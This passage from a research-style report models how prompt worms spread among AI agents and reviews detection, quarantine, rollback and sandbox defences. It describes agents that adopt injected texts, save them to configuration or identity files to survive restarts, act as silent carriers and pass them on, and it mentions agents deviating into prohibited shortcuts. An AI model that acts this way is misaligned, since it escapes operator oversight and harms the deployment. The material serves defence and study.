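In the epidemic model, new members of a fully linked group are more agents to infect. In the opinion model, they also outvote the attacker, although adding agents hardly helps when the attacker is the hub. In the experiments, going from four to eight agents generally lowered the attacker's success, but least when the attacker was at the hub.

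Isolating healthy agents as a precaution could therefore make the remaining ones more likely to be infected, which never happens in the epidemic models. If an agent has one infected neighbour and four healthy ones, the infected neighbour supplies 20% of the outside influence on it. If the operator isolates two of the healthy neighbours, that share rises to 33%.

Whether the epidemic or the opinion model better fits a prompt worm depends on how agents adopt it. Abedini and colleagues explicitly exclude prompt injection, and their attacker cannot rewrite another agent's instructions. The epidemic model is closer for a worm that takes over an agent as soon as the agent reads a file. The opinion model is more relevant when agents argue for a plan over many messages, as they did in Papadopoulos's pairings and on the message board in the Hugging Face incident.

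### Copies of the same model

People who catch the same virus have different immune systems, but two agents may run the same model with the same instructions. In that case, a text that works on one is more likely to work on the other. In an earlier example, one text had q = 0.4 on every link, and another had an even chance of q = 0.8 or no effect. The gap between the two grows with each generation.

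Two texts with the same average q can cause outbreaks of different average size. Suppose a large network has the same growth factors as the 18-agent company, 1.35 at q = 0.4 and 2.7 at q = 0.8. In the fifth generation, the text with a constant q of 0.4 causes an average of 1.35⁵ ≈ 4.5 new infections. The all-or-nothing text causes none half the time and an average of 2.7⁵ ≈ 143 the other half, so its overall average is about 72.

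Seeing one agent infect another can also change the operator's estimate for the next link. If q is 0.4 for every text, the estimate stays at 0.4. With the all-or-nothing text, the operator then knows that the text works and should double the estimate to 0.8.

Real cases lie between these extremes. AgentWorm infected GLM-5 in 56% of trials, but the rate ranged from 16% to 92% across the nine pairings of route and task. Suppose an attacker picks one of the nine at random, and that pairing's success rate stays the same at every step. With a fixed rate of 56%, an infection would complete five steps in a row about 5% of the time, but averaging over the nine pairings gives 21%. The chance that the next step succeeds rises from 56% to 69% after one success and to 78% after two. Waiting for several confirmed infections before acting is therefore more dangerous than a fixed q would suggest.

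Using different models can help if they have different weaknesses. Suppose the 18-agent company's routers run one model and its workers another, and a text has q = 0.8 on one model and no effect on the other. If the text works only on routers, they can infect each other but no workers, and the growth factor is 0.8. If it works only on workers, the growth factor is zero, as long as the shared folder is closed. If every agent ran the vulnerable model, the growth factor would be 2.7.

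How much protection a mix of models gives in practice depends on how the worm spreads. AgentWorm's retyped messages succeeded against 96% of agents running Minimax-M2.5 but only 31% of those running Kimi-K2.5. But skill packages succeeded 87% to 91% of the time against four of the five models, and 53% against Kimi-K2.5. Mixing those four models would do little to stop a worm that spreads through skill packages.

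Papadopoulos's results also show that models cannot be ranked on a single scale of resistance. GPT-5.4 did not adopt an idea about AI supremacy in the coding team, but it was about as susceptible as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 to texts that made agents perform an action. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted all of those texts.

### Infections without a source and cures that spread

An outbreak of measles has to begin with someone who caught it elsewhere. An AI agent can start one by itself, if it thinks of a prohibited shortcut and writes the idea where others can adopt it. Wu and colleagues call this accidental mutation. If each of M decisions has an independent probability p of such a deviation, the chance of at least one is

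1 − (1 − p)^M.

Suppose each agent in the 18-agent company makes 200 decisions a day, and each decision has a probability p of 1 in 100,000 of being a deviation. The company's agents then make 3,600 decisions a day, with a 3.5% chance of at least one deviation each day and a 66% chance over 30 days. Wu's team points out that shared instructions and model versions can also make deviations cluster. The company would then have more days with no deviations and some days with several.

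New introductions keep bringing an infection back even when its growth factor is below the threshold of 1, where it would otherwise disappear for good. At q = 0.2, where the growth factor is 0.67, the next-generation matrix gives an average of about 2.5 infections per deviation if all 18 agents are equally likely to deviate first. The company would have to clean an infected agent about every 11 days, indefinitely, and blocking outside messages would not help. No one has measured p for working agents, and Wu's experiments did not produce an outbreak that started and spread on its own.

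Recovery also differs from the epidemic models, which remove infected agents at a fixed rate regardless of their neighbours. In some of Papadopoulos's experiments, the clean agents had a warning about self-spreading ideas in their identity files. They often persuaded the infected agent to remove the text from its own identity file, so a conversation that could have spread the infection cured it.

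The removal rate in the calculation must rise with the number of warned neighbours. In the earlier example, an infected router made 0.4 successful transmissions a day to each neighbour and the operator cleaned it at a rate of 0.6 a day, so q was 0.4. If a warning makes four of each router's eight workers completely immune, the growth factor falls from 1.35 to 1.02, still slightly above the threshold. If each warned worker also cures an infected router at a rate of 0.1 a day, the router's removal rate rises to 1.0, its q falls to 0.4 ÷ 1.4 = 0.29, and the growth factor drops to 0.83.

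Some agents recovered without help. When the researchers put an action text in the identity file of an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent refused to spread the text, deleted it and warned its partner. Zhang's team saw no such recovery in 90 trials across all nine pairings of route and task. Each time, the text was still in the agent's configuration file after five restarts. The models and texts differed, so the two results are compatible, but an operator cannot count on infected agents to recover on their own.

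### How much a warning protects

A warning in an agent's standing instructions would be a vaccine that is very easy to give, but the two studies found different results on how well it works. In *Mind Viruses*, agents gained near-total immunity from one paragraph that described ideas that spread between agents and told the agent to refuse any request that asked it both to do something and to pass the request on. The researchers tried to defeat this warning by evolving new texts for 15 generations against warned agents running Claude Haiku 4.5. None of the more than 150 texts spread beyond one hop, and the best infected about 5% of the agents it reached directly.

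Zhang's team tested three sets of instructions based on advice that OpenClaw users had published. Each set included the previous one.

| Instructions | Web pages | Skill packages | Retyped messages | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 54% | 81% | 59% | 65% |
| General caution | 45% | 65% | 55% | 55% |
| Treat outside content as data | 45% | 75% | 40% | 53% |
| Do not let outside content change configuration files | 25% | 50% | 35% | 37% |

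The rise from 65% to 75% for skill packages could easily be chance, because each figure comes from only 60 trials. The fall to 37% overall is large enough to take seriously. If q in the 18-agent company equaled these overall rates, the strictest instructions would lower the growth factor from 2.19 to 1.25, so the infection would still grow even if every agent had them. If warnings gave agents full immunity and there were no shared folder, the company would need to warn only its two routers.

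The content of the warnings is the most obvious reason for the difference. The warning paragraph in *Mind Viruses* describes the one feature that every prompt worm in the study needed, a request to pass something on. None of Zhang's instructions mention spreading. But the attacks also differed in how they reached agents. AgentWorm could arrive in a skill package, which agents expect to follow, whereas Papadopoulos's texts had to persuade agents through messages. Even with the strictest instructions, AgentWorm's retyped messages succeeded 35% of the time, so the delivery route cannot explain the whole difference.

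Zhang and colleagues give another reason for the protective rule's failures. Once the worm's text was in the configuration file, the model read it alongside the rule, gave both equal authority, and tended to follow whichever was more specific. That problem arises only after the agent has saved the text. The warned agents in *Mind Viruses* also kept their warning in a file they could rewrite, but they almost always recognised the infectious text before saving it.

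The two studies also used different models, and neither team tested its warnings against the other's attacks. The strong result is therefore good evidence that an explicit warning stops this kind of persuasive message on Claude Haiku 4.5. It is weaker evidence about skill packages, other models, or attackers who start from known ways of getting a model to ignore its instructions, an approach Papadopoulos's team did not try. The warning is still worth adding because it is only one paragraph long, but the operator should test it on each model and route before lowering q in the calculation.

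### The search for an outbreak on Moltbook

If prompt worms spread as readily as the laboratory figures suggest, they should have turned up on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had tens of thousands of active agents at its peak. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched about 700,000 posts collected up to 18 March 2026, after removing one large spam campaign. They used keyword searches and a language model to find about 2,000 posts, by around 400 authors, that seemed designed to spread themselves. They then looked for copies of these posts in other posts.

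It found several attempts but no clear success. In the most prominent case, seven accounts posted at matching intervals and produced most of the copies. A few other agents followed the instructions and reposted the text, but when the seven accounts stopped, the reposts soon stopped too. An infection that was spreading from agent to agent should have continued without them. A joke religion called Crustafarianism lasted slightly longer after its main promoter slowed down, though some of that activity may have come from people who liked the joke.

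The researchers also built a small imitation of Moltbook and evolved texts to spread on it. Some posts infected the agent that read them, but none of the texts infected a second agent through the first one's posts, even when they asked for something harmless. Agents were warier of social media posts than of direct messages, and the other posts distracted them. When an infected agent did repost the text, it mixed in other material it had read. A version that used a script to overwrite the identity file avoided much of this dilution, completing one hop about 60% of the time on Gemini 3 Flash and about 5% on GPT-5.4.

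These results suggest that adding agents to a busy forum does not increase the growth factor in proportion. The earlier growth factor of 34 for a board with 1,200 agents depends on every agent reading a message from every other agent. If each infected agent's message reached only 20 readers before newer posts buried it, the same failure rate of 2.87% would give a growth factor of 20 × 0.0287 = 0.57. The growth factor would be lower still if the surrounding posts made readers less likely to adopt the message.

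The search could have missed subtler cases because it began with keywords for explicit requests to repost or change instructions. The imitation was also limited, because agents recognised the names of the same few members and may have seen little point in posting to them again. Moltbook is also only one kind of deployment. Its agents mostly saw posts from strangers, while the 18-agent company's workers receive tasks from a router and are supposed to act on them.

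## Detecting compromised agents

Researchers who searched Moltbook for prompt worms could see only public posts. An operator can see much more of what its own agents do, including their private messages, tool use and file changes. But none of this shows directly whether an agent has adopted injected instructions, so the operator has to act on suspicion and will quarantine some healthy agents and leave some infected ones running.

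### What a detector can see

The table gives invented examples of the evidence available in the company's deployment.

| Evidence | Possible sign of infection | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and tool results | A mail summary asks readers to copy a passage | A request in unfamiliar wording |
| Tool calls | The coding agent tries to delete a folder | A silent carrier |
| File changes | The report agent edits its own startup file | An agent that passes the text on without saving it |
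| Position in the graph | Three workers start behaving oddly after hearing from the same router | The first agent infected |

The detectors that need the least compute are small models that screen each tool result before the agent reads it. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen of them on τ-bench and on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking tasks. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for each task with no attacker present, so every alarm was false. False-alarm rates ranged from zero to 93%. One detector, PIGuard, flagged a message confirming a password change and would have stopped 60% of the AgentDojo tasks.

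Liu then set each detector to allow 1% false alarms and counted the injections it caught. PIGuard caught 95% on BIPIA, a benchmark that overlaps with its training data, but only 2% on AgentDojo. A detector from Horizon-Labs did best on the two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo (82%) and τ-bench (100%), but caught only 38% on BIPIA. A high published score is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work in another deployment. False-alarm rates carried over better between the two agent benchmarks, and an operator can measure them on harmless traffic. Liu used only fixed attacks, so an attacker who adapted to a particular detector would probably get more injections past it.

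Blocking harmful tool calls can hide an infection. Matsuoka points out that a filter can stop AgentWorm's harmful command without stopping the worm from saving itself and spreading. The agent is then a silent carrier and could do damage later if someone widened its permissions.

File changes are useful evidence because a worm that survives restarts has to save itself somewhere. An alert on any edit to a startup file works whatever the wording, whereas a search for known text can miss versions that agents retype, as Zhang and colleagues note. Papadopoulos and colleagues used memory files to judge infection in their team of coding agents, because transcripts and later questioning gave noisy results. However, they had warned each agent that its context was about to disappear and given it a last chance to write to its memory file, which an operator would not normally do. Even then, one model,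 DeepSeek V3.2, wrote nothing to its file in the test about AI welfare.

An operator who runs the models directly can also examine their internal activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) proposes a detector that uses these activations. Companies that rent a model over the internet usually cannot see them.

### Combining an agent's messages with its neighbours'

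A graph-based detector judges each agent partly by the agents it communicates with. *G-Safeguard* repeats four steps after each round of messages:

1. A text-embedding model encodes each agent's messages as a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same for the messages sent over each link.
2. A graph neural network combines each agent's numbers with those of the agents that write to it and of the links between them. Repeating this step brings in information from agents further away.
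3. A final calculation turns the result into a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the agent is compromised.
4. The system cuts the outgoing links of every agent whose score is above a threshold.

The second step matters because it can distinguish workers whose own messages look equally suspicious. Suppose each agent's encoding is a single number, its suspicion level. Two workers each have a level of 0.5 from their own messages, but one worker's router has a level of 0.9 and the other's has 0.1. If the detector weights the worker's own level at 0.6 and its router's at 0.4, the workers score 0.66 and 0.34. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags only the worker with the suspicious router. Real encodings contain hundreds of numbers, and the detector learns the weights in training.

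### G-Safeguard, trained on labelled attacks

*G-Safeguard* trained its detector on conversations in which the attackers were known, then tested it on agents connected in chain, tree, star and random layouts, using five models from 2024. In the main test, some agents argued for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. The table shows the share of agents behaving wrongly or maliciously in the star layout for four of the five models.

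| Model | At the start | After three rounds, no defence | After three rounds, with G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 29% | 49% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 56% | 34% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26% | 57% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25% | 74% | 29% |

About a quarter to a third of the agents were already wrong before they exchanged messages, so G-Safeguard prevented nearly all further spread.

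G-Safeguard was less consistent when attackers relayed malicious tool results. The team chose injections that had failed when used directly on GPT-4o-mini. Without a defense, the share of GPT-4o-mini agents behaving maliciously in the star layout still rose from 3% to 40% over three rounds. G-Safeguard held it at 4%. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the share was higher with G-Safeguard than without it in all four layouts, reaching 25% instead of 17% in the star.

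A detector trained on groups of eight agents also worked on groups of 20 to 80 without retraining. After three rounds, the share of agents behaving wrongly in a group of 80 was 2% with the detector and 23% without it. In a group of 65, it was 12% with the detector and 51% without it.

### BlindGuard, trained without attacks

A company may have no labelled examples of infected agents. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a detector using only conversations between healthy agents. It encodes each agent's messages and combines the result with the average encoding for the agent's neighbours and for the whole group. During training, it adds random noise to some encodings to create artificial attackers, and learns to place healthy agents close together and the artificial attackers further away. In use, it gives an agent a higher anomaly score the less that agent resembles the rest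 of the group.

Miao and colleagues compared the two detectors on GPT-4o-mini agents, again with attackers that defended wrong answers. The ranking score in the table is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen attacker higher than a randomly chosen healthy agent, which would be 50% for guessing.

| Layout | Attack success, no defence | With G-Safeguard | With BlindGuard | Ranking score, G-Safeguard | Ranking score, BlindGuard |
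|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 42% | 19% | 24% | 100% | 80% |
| Tree | 33% | 19% | 24% | 100% | 75% |
| Star | 50% | 19% | 22% | 100% | 86% |
| Random | 42% | 19% | 30% | 99% | 75% |

G-Safeguard did better when it had trained on the same kind of attack. When it trained on these attacks but was tested on false memories planted in agents, its ranking score fell to 60% to 64%, while BlindGuard scored 73% to 79%. BlindGuard also worked in larger groups, lowering attack success from 30% to 6% with 20 agents and from 21% to 4% with 50.

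These tests gave BlindGuard an advantage that an operator would not have. Every group contained exactly three attackers, and the detector always flagged the three most suspicious agents. When the team used a fixed threshold instead, the success rate of planted-memory attacks in the star layout rose from 9% to 16%, compared with 27% with no defence.

Miao and colleagues also report that BlindGuard's typical mistakes were flagging healthy agents that reasoned in an unusual style and missing attackers that stayed on topic and added plausible caveats. In one star-shaped group, it flagged the healthy agent at the centre and missed the attacker at the edge, but cutting the centre's outgoing links still stopped the spread.

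In groups with no attacker, the detector barely changed the accuracy of the answers. But the agents in these groups all answered the same question and then voted, so losing a few healthy ones would make little difference. The invented company has only one mail agent, and wrongly cutting it off would leave the mail unanswered.

Neither team describes a test in which the injected text told agents to copy it. Other agents could adopt a wrong answer and repeat it, which is closer to the opinion model than to a prompt worm. A silent carrier might write an accurate summary with one extra request in it, and these results give little indication of whether either detector would detect it. The models are also old, since all of G-Safeguard's results and BlindGuard's main results come from models released in 2024, although the BlindGuard team added Qwen3 models from 2025. GAMMAF, a 2026 benchmark for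 graph-based detectors, also uses simulated debates and counts wrong answers, according to *CatchBench* (2026).

### Results on other systems

Both detectors did much worse when other researchers tested them in new settings. In *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained G-Safeguard on artificial tool attacks, following its official recipe, then tested it on agents that had behaved unsafely with no attacker planted among them. Its ranking score was 51%, about the same as guessing. On two sets of planted attackers it scored 33% and 29%, so it usually rated healthy agents more suspicious than the attackers. Retraining the same design on data from each setting raised the three scores to 70%, 84% and 92%.

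BlindGuard scored 79% on one set of planted attackers but only 46% on the agents that had become unsafe without an attacker. Yu and colleagues explain that these agents drifted into unsafe behavior together, so none stood out from the group. A worm that had already infected most of a team could cause the same problem.

In *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested both detectors on a film recommender in which some agents represented users and others represented films. G-Safeguard reduced the spread of planted misinformation among user agents in every setting, but made almost no difference among film agents in the most sparsely connected settings. BlindGuard helped most user agents moderately, but helped few film agents. Hu's team suggests that BlindGuard struggled because some film agents had many more contacts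 than others. It may therefore also struggle in a company whose routers and workers have very different numbers of contacts. The team also studied a self-copying attack but did not test either detector against it.

### False alarms when few agents are infected

Suppose the invented company has grown to 200 agents and four are infected. Its detector catches 90% of infected agents and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones. On average, it flags 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 infected agents and 196 × 0.05 = 9.8 healthy ones. The operator therefore quarantines about 13 agents, most of them healthy, and leaves an average of 0.4 infected agents running. The chance that at least one infected agent is still running is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%.

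Most of the alarms are false because healthy agents outnumber infected ones by 49 to 1. Even a detector that caught every infected agent would still flag 9.8 healthy ones along with the four infected. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1% would help much more, leaving about two healthy agents among the five or six in quarantine.

These assumed rates are also better than most of the measured ones. If attackers' and healthy agents' scores follow bell curves of equal width, catching 90% of attackers with a 5% false-alarm rate requires a ranking score of about 98%. A detector with a ranking score of 80%, which BlindGuard achieved in the chain layout, would catch only about 32% of attackers at the same false-alarm rate. The company would then quarantine 11 agents, only one or two of them infected, and leave 2.7 infected agents running.

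The false-alarm rate can also rise after the operator has set the threshold. When Yu and colleagues set BlindGuard to flag 5% of harmless traffic, it blocked 12% to 30% of the traffic on other harmless tasks. At a 20% false-alarm rate, the company would quarantine 39 healthy agents to catch fewer than four infected ones.

Running the detector more often also produces more false alarms. If each of the 200 agents reads 100 tool results a day, a screening model with a 1% false-alarm rate produces about 200 false alarms a day. The operator could wait for two alarms about the same agent before acting. If the errors were independent, two checks with the original rates would flag 3.2 infected agents and only 0.5 healthy ones. But an agent with an unusual job may set off a false alarm every time, and waiting for a second alarm gives the infection another round to spread.

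### The cost of waiting

If infections double each round, waiting three rounds turns four infected agents into 32. Misinformation spread about this fast at first in one of the groups that *G-Safeguard* left undefended. Among DeepSeek-V3 agents connected in a random layout, the share behaving wrongly rose from 24% to 47% in the first round. Growth then slowed as fewer healthy agents remained, with the share reaching 70% and then 76%.

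Waiting does make the alarms more accurate. When 32 agents are infected, the company's detector flags about 29 of them and eight healthy agents, so over three-quarters of the alarms are correct. But it misses about three infected agents, nearly as many as there were when the operator started waiting.

A good detector can fail to stop an outbreak if it runs too rarely. Suppose each infected agent infects one more every round, and each check catches 90% of the infected agents. Checking every round multiplies the number of infected agents by 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, so the infection soon dies out. Checking every three rounds multiplies it by 8 × 0.1 = 0.8, so the infection still shrinks. Checking every four rounds multiplies it by 16 × 0.1 = 1.6, so the infection grows.

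This calculation assumes that an agent missed once may be caught next time. Suppose instead that one in ten newly infected agents is a silent carrier that the detector never recognises, and that it catches the rest immediately, so it still catches 90% of new infections. Each carrier infects one agent per round, and a tenth of those become carriers, so the number of carriers grows by 10% per round even if the operator checks every round. An operator needs to know whether the detector misses infected agents at random or keeps missing the same kind.

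Delay can also undermine a detector that looks for unusual agents. Suppose that in the 18-agent company all healthy agents write alike, all infected agents write alike, and the two groups' writing has nothing in common. With three infected agents, each resembles only 17% of the 18 agents, counting itself, and stands out. With ten, each infected agent resembles 56% of them and each healthy agent only 44%, so the detector starts flagging the healthy agents.

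The calculation itself adds little delay. BlindGuard lengthened three rounds of conversation from 0.53 to 0.56 minutes on average. However, both detectors can only score what agents have already written, and a person reviewing every alarm may take much longer than a round.

### Choosing a response to an alarm

Quarantining on suspicion stops the spread soonest but loses the most work. In the 200-agent example, the operator quarantines 2.7 healthy agents for every infected one. This is worthwhile if leaving an infected agent at work would do more than 2.7 times as much harm as losing a healthy agent for the same period.

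This comparison depends on the agent's position. In the original 18-agent company with q = 0.4 and no shared folder, an infected worker causes 2.2 further infections on average under SIR, and an infected router causes 4.9. But quarantining a router leaves its eight workers without assignments unless something takes over its work. If the quarantine begins before the agent has infected others, it prevents 2.2 infections per idle agent for a worker and 0.5 for a router. The operator should therefore want stronger evidence before quarantining a router, or use a milder measure such as having a person approve its messages.

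Another milder measure is to block the agent's outgoing messages first, as G-Safeguard does. The agent can keep working, and the operator can release its messages if the alarm was false. This contains a silent carrier if the block also covers shared stores, but it does not stop an agent from deleting files or sending money.

Responses can also depend on how strong the suspicion is. T-Guard, another defence that Hu and colleagues adapted for their film recommender, blocks all memory updates involving the most suspicious agents, blocks only some updates for less suspicious ones, and lets the rest proceed. It slowed the spread of planted ideas and lowered their final level, but the team did not report how much each degree of restriction contributed. The system in *When Agents Go Rogue* also makes larger corrections to agents that deviate further from normal.

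### Tracing an infected agent's contacts

In human epidemics, contact tracers find the people an infected person has met, then test them or ask them to isolate. An operator can use message logs to do the same with agents. But quarantining every flagged agent's contacts would be wasteful. If each of the 200 agents has five randomly chosen neighbours, the 13 flagged agents have about 55 other neighbours. Quarantining these along with the flagged agents would shut down a third of the company to find, at most, the average of 0.4 infected agents that the detector missed.

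Tracing works better once someone has confirmed that an agent is infected. If that agent has had time to pass the text on and q is 0.4, each neighbour has a 40% chance of being infected, compared with 2% for the average agent in the example. An alarm about a neighbour is then 92% likely to be correct, instead of 27%. A neighbour with no alarm still has a 7% chance of being infected. The operator could quarantine the neighbours that the detector flags and hold the others' outgoing messages until a further check.

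Yu's team built a simple form of tracing into their detector, FGLGuard. It gives each agent the highest score among its own and those of the agents that write to it, because an agent's text may look clean when the unsafe material came from a neighbour. If the threshold stays the same, this catches more unsafe behaviour but raises more false alarms. If an agent has five neighbours writing to it and each score has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the agent's false-alarm rate rises to 26%. To bring it back to 5%, the operator would have to raise the threshold until each score had only a 0.85% chance of a false alarm. *PropGuard* (2026) also traces suspicious paths through the graph, and *INFA-Guard* (2026) keeps monitoring agents that its detector has classified as healthy.

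Tracing backwards can find a hub that the detector missed. In the 18-agent company without a shared folder, a worker that reads nothing from outside can only have caught the infection from its router. The router may also have infected any of its other seven workers, so the operator should check them next. If the folder is open, any of the other 15 workers could also be the source, and the operator would need the log of opened notes to narrow them down.

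## Isolating and cleaning an agent

Once an operator concludes from an alarm or a traced contact that an agent is infected, they have to isolate it, remove the injected text from everything it will read again, and put it back to work. Researchers have studied this stage far less than prevention. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, counted 452 safeguards in the literature. Only 14 of them correct a compromised state, and only two deal with recovery.

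### The order of the steps

Suppose the invented company's mail agent is infected. The operator could proceed in this order:

1. Block the agent's outgoing messages and its writes to files. This slows the spread immediately. The operator should do it in the message server and the file system, because an infected agent may ignore a request to stop.
2. Revoke the agent's passwords and access keys. The agent may have a path that the map missed, and an attacker may have copied the keys.
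3. Hold messages that the agent has sent but nobody has read. Its last summary may still be waiting in the coordinator's queue.
4. Freeze the notes folder and any other shared store the agent could write to.
5. Copy the evidence, including logs, memory, configuration files and the held messages. The next step will overwrite some of it.
6. Restore the agent's persistent state from a trusted copy made before the infection.
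7. Test the agent while it is still cut off.
8. Reconnect it in stages.

Matsuoka recommends a similar order and groups most of the early measures into a single emergency action. These measures work even if nobody yet knows where the injected text is or what activates it.

Collecting evidence first would give the infection time to spread. In the earlier example, an infected router made 0.4 successful transmissions a day to each neighbour. With nine healthy neighbours, copying files for four hours before blocking the router's messages would allow about 0.6 further infections on average. Agents that exchange messages every minute could do much more damage in that time.

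Matsuoka recommends making shared storage read-only. This stops an infected agent from adding notes, but other agents can still read what it has already written. The operator therefore also needs to hide everything the agent has written since the earliest time it could have been infected, or block access to the storage until someone has checked it.

The evidence should cover more than the model. Matsuoka's list includes startup prompts, skills, tool descriptions, memory databases and stored summaries, because an investigator who compares only model weights can miss the most likely hiding places.

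Choosing the trusted copy can be hard. Suppose the company makes a backup every night, the mail agent catches the infection on Tuesday morning, and the operator discovers it on Friday. The backups from Tuesday to Thursday may contain the injected text. Monday's should be clean, but restoring it loses several days of notes. If the agent was a silent carrier for longer than anyone realises, Monday's backup is infected too. Matsuoka suggests rebuilding memory from records whose origin is known instead of restoring a whole database unexamined. For example, the company could rebuild the mail agent's notes from its customers' original emails, leaving out the message that carried the worm.

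The injected instructions may also include one to delete the backups. Matsuoka therefore advises denying ordinary agents access to backup accounts and keeping at least one copy offline or under separate administration.

### Why a restart may not clean the agent

A restart clears an agent's working input but not its startup files, where AgentWorm saves its text. When Zhang and colleagues restarted infected agents five times, the harmful task ran again after 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on the route of infection. Replacing the model also leaves these files in place, and the new model reads them.

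Many agent frameworks can return an agent to a checkpoint, a saved record of its earlier state. Wu, Li and colleagues examined 12 checkpoint systems in *Safe to Resume?* (2026) and found that the systems save three different kinds of state. The last column of the table applies their findings to a prompt worm.

| What the checkpoint saves | Example | Where injected text could survive |
|---|---|---|
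| Conversation, memory and pending tasks | LangGraph | Files on disk, or the checkpoint itself if it came after the infection |
| Project files | Hermes, Cline | The conversation, or files outside the project |
| The whole machine, including running programs | E2B | The snapshot itself, if it came after the infection |

Cline, a coding agent, lets the user restore the project files and the task history separately. Restoring only the files leaves any injected text in the history, where the agent will read it again. Hermes makes a checkpoint just before the agent changes a file, which could preserve the files from before a worm saved itself. But its rollback removes only the latest turn of the conversation, and an AgentWorm conversation could run to eight turns. Hermes also keeps one personality file for all sessions on a machine, according to Zhang and colleagues, so restoring a single project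 may leave an infected personality file in place.

A rollback also leaves the outside world unchanged. Wu, Li and colleagues describe a coding agent that removes malware from a project, scans the result and records that it passed. If the operator then restores the older files but keeps the agent's later memory, the agent may release the malware as checked software. The team exploited mismatches of this kind in three attacks, which got malware past a check, forwarded mail without permission and made a payment twice.

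*ACRFence* (2026) explains how restoring an agent can lead to a double payment. The model may generate a new reference number for a payment it has already made, so the bank treats the repeat as a new transaction. None of the 12 major frameworks in that survey guarantees that a tool call takes effect only once. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that restoring a checkpoint can repeat outside actions unless the system records which ones have already taken effect.

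Before restarting the mail agent, the company should therefore list the emails the agent has sent since the infection and any changes it has made in outside services, and decide what to do about each. The company should also clear the agent's pending tasks. Otherwise the restored agent might find "send summary to coordinator" in its queue and send the infected summary again.

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system in which the agent cleans up after itself. After a tool call, the agent checks its surroundings against a written rule, such as a ban on copying sensitive files into an unprotected folder. If it finds a violation, it repairs the damage and then writes a rule to block similar plans in future. Detection, repair and prevention of repeats each succeeded more than 90% of the time.

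This is good evidence that agents can correct many of their own mistakes, but weak evidence that they can remove a prompt worm, because an infected agent may regard the injected text as part of its job. AgentWorm's victims never removed the text from their configuration files. Having the operator clean the agent from outside is safer, though a rule that blocks similar plans could still help if the agent cannot edit it.

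### AgentWorm's tests of blocked commands and a sandbox

Zhang and colleagues tested two kinds of control built into OpenClaw. One restricts shell commands, the text commands an agent uses to run programs on its computer. The other is a sandbox that runs the agent's tools in a temporary container and discards any file changes when the session ends. The team ran 180 trials of each setup, covering four models, three routes of infection and three harmful tasks.

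| Share of trials in which the agent | No added control | Shell commands restricted | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved the injected text | 79% | 75% | 0% |
| Ran the harmful task | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Passed the text on | 76% | 70% | 0% |

Restricting commands stopped the harmful task every time but barely affected the worm. The small falls in the other two rows could be due to chance. OpenClaw has a separate tool for writing files, so an agent that cannot run the harmful command can still be a silent carrier, saving the worm's text in its configuration and sending it to others. If these rates were the transmission probabilities in the 18-agent company, restricting commands would lower the growth factor only from 2.56 to 2.36.

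Restricting commands scored a perfect 0% on the paper's main measure, which requires all three steps. But the carriers could still cause damage if the attacker switched to a task that needs no shell commands.

The sandbox worked because the worm's changes never reached the real configuration file. This protection comes from the sandbox's design, so it should hold whichever model the agent runs. With such a sandbox, restarting the agent does remove a worm that depends on the agent's own files.

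The result does not extend to text stored outside the sandbox. If the invented company sandboxed its mail agent, the worm could still survive in the inbox, in the notes folder if the agent could write to it, or in messages already sent to the coordinator. The agent could read the text again after every restart. The worm that Måløy described in Copilot for Word needs no access to an agent's configuration because it travels in the documents themselves. The test of onward spread also took place in a fresh channel, so it provides little evidence about copies that an agent forwards before its session ends.

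A sandbox that discards everything also discards useful memory, such as the customer preferences a mail agent has to remember. But any place where the agent can save those preferences could also hold injected text. One option would be to let the agent save notes but require a person to approve changes to startup files. Zhang's team also warns that a flaw in the sandbox could let a worm escape.

Few operators seem to use these controls. Zhang and colleagues found 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files on GitHub. None turned on the sandbox, and only three restricted commands. Fourteen of the files came from active deployments, and none used either control. With a sample this small, the true share of active deployments using the sandbox could still be as high as 19%, and companies that publish their settings may differ from those that keep them private.

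Many users had clearly thought about security, since 29 of 36 backup files from people's own setups required callers to log in. Requiring a login does not stop AgentWorm, which arrives through conversations the agent is already allowed to have. Some users may have neglected security because it was inconvenient. One reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day approving commands, and loosened the setting.

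### Pruning, replacing, rewriting and repairing

The operator also has to decide what to do with an infected agent's place in the team. Researchers have tested four remedies, and the table shows how each would apply to a prompt worm.

| Remedy | What changes | Where the infection can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning | The system blocks the agent's outgoing links | In the agent and in messages it has already sent |
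| Replacing | Another agent takes its place | In shared stores, or in the agent that supplied the copy |
| Rewriting | A filter edits the agent's replies | In the agent's own files |
| Repairing and replaying | The system cleans the original source and reruns the later steps | In sources it missed and in outside services |

*G-Safeguard* prunes links, which is simple but leaves other agents without the pruned agent's work. *INFA-Guard* distinguishes the original attackers from the agents they have converted. It replaces each attacker with a copy of the agent it rates least likely to be an attacker, including that agent's model, role, memory and tools. A language model rewrites the converted agents' replies to remove misleading or unsafe content. These agents are expected to recover as they receive more healthy messages than harmful ones.

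Converted agents also need to be dealt with because they keep spreading the attack after the attackers are gone. *INFA-Guard* found that dealing with only the attackers, rather than both groups, left the share of agents behaving wrongly after three rounds 30% higher in tool attacks and 11% higher in memory attacks.

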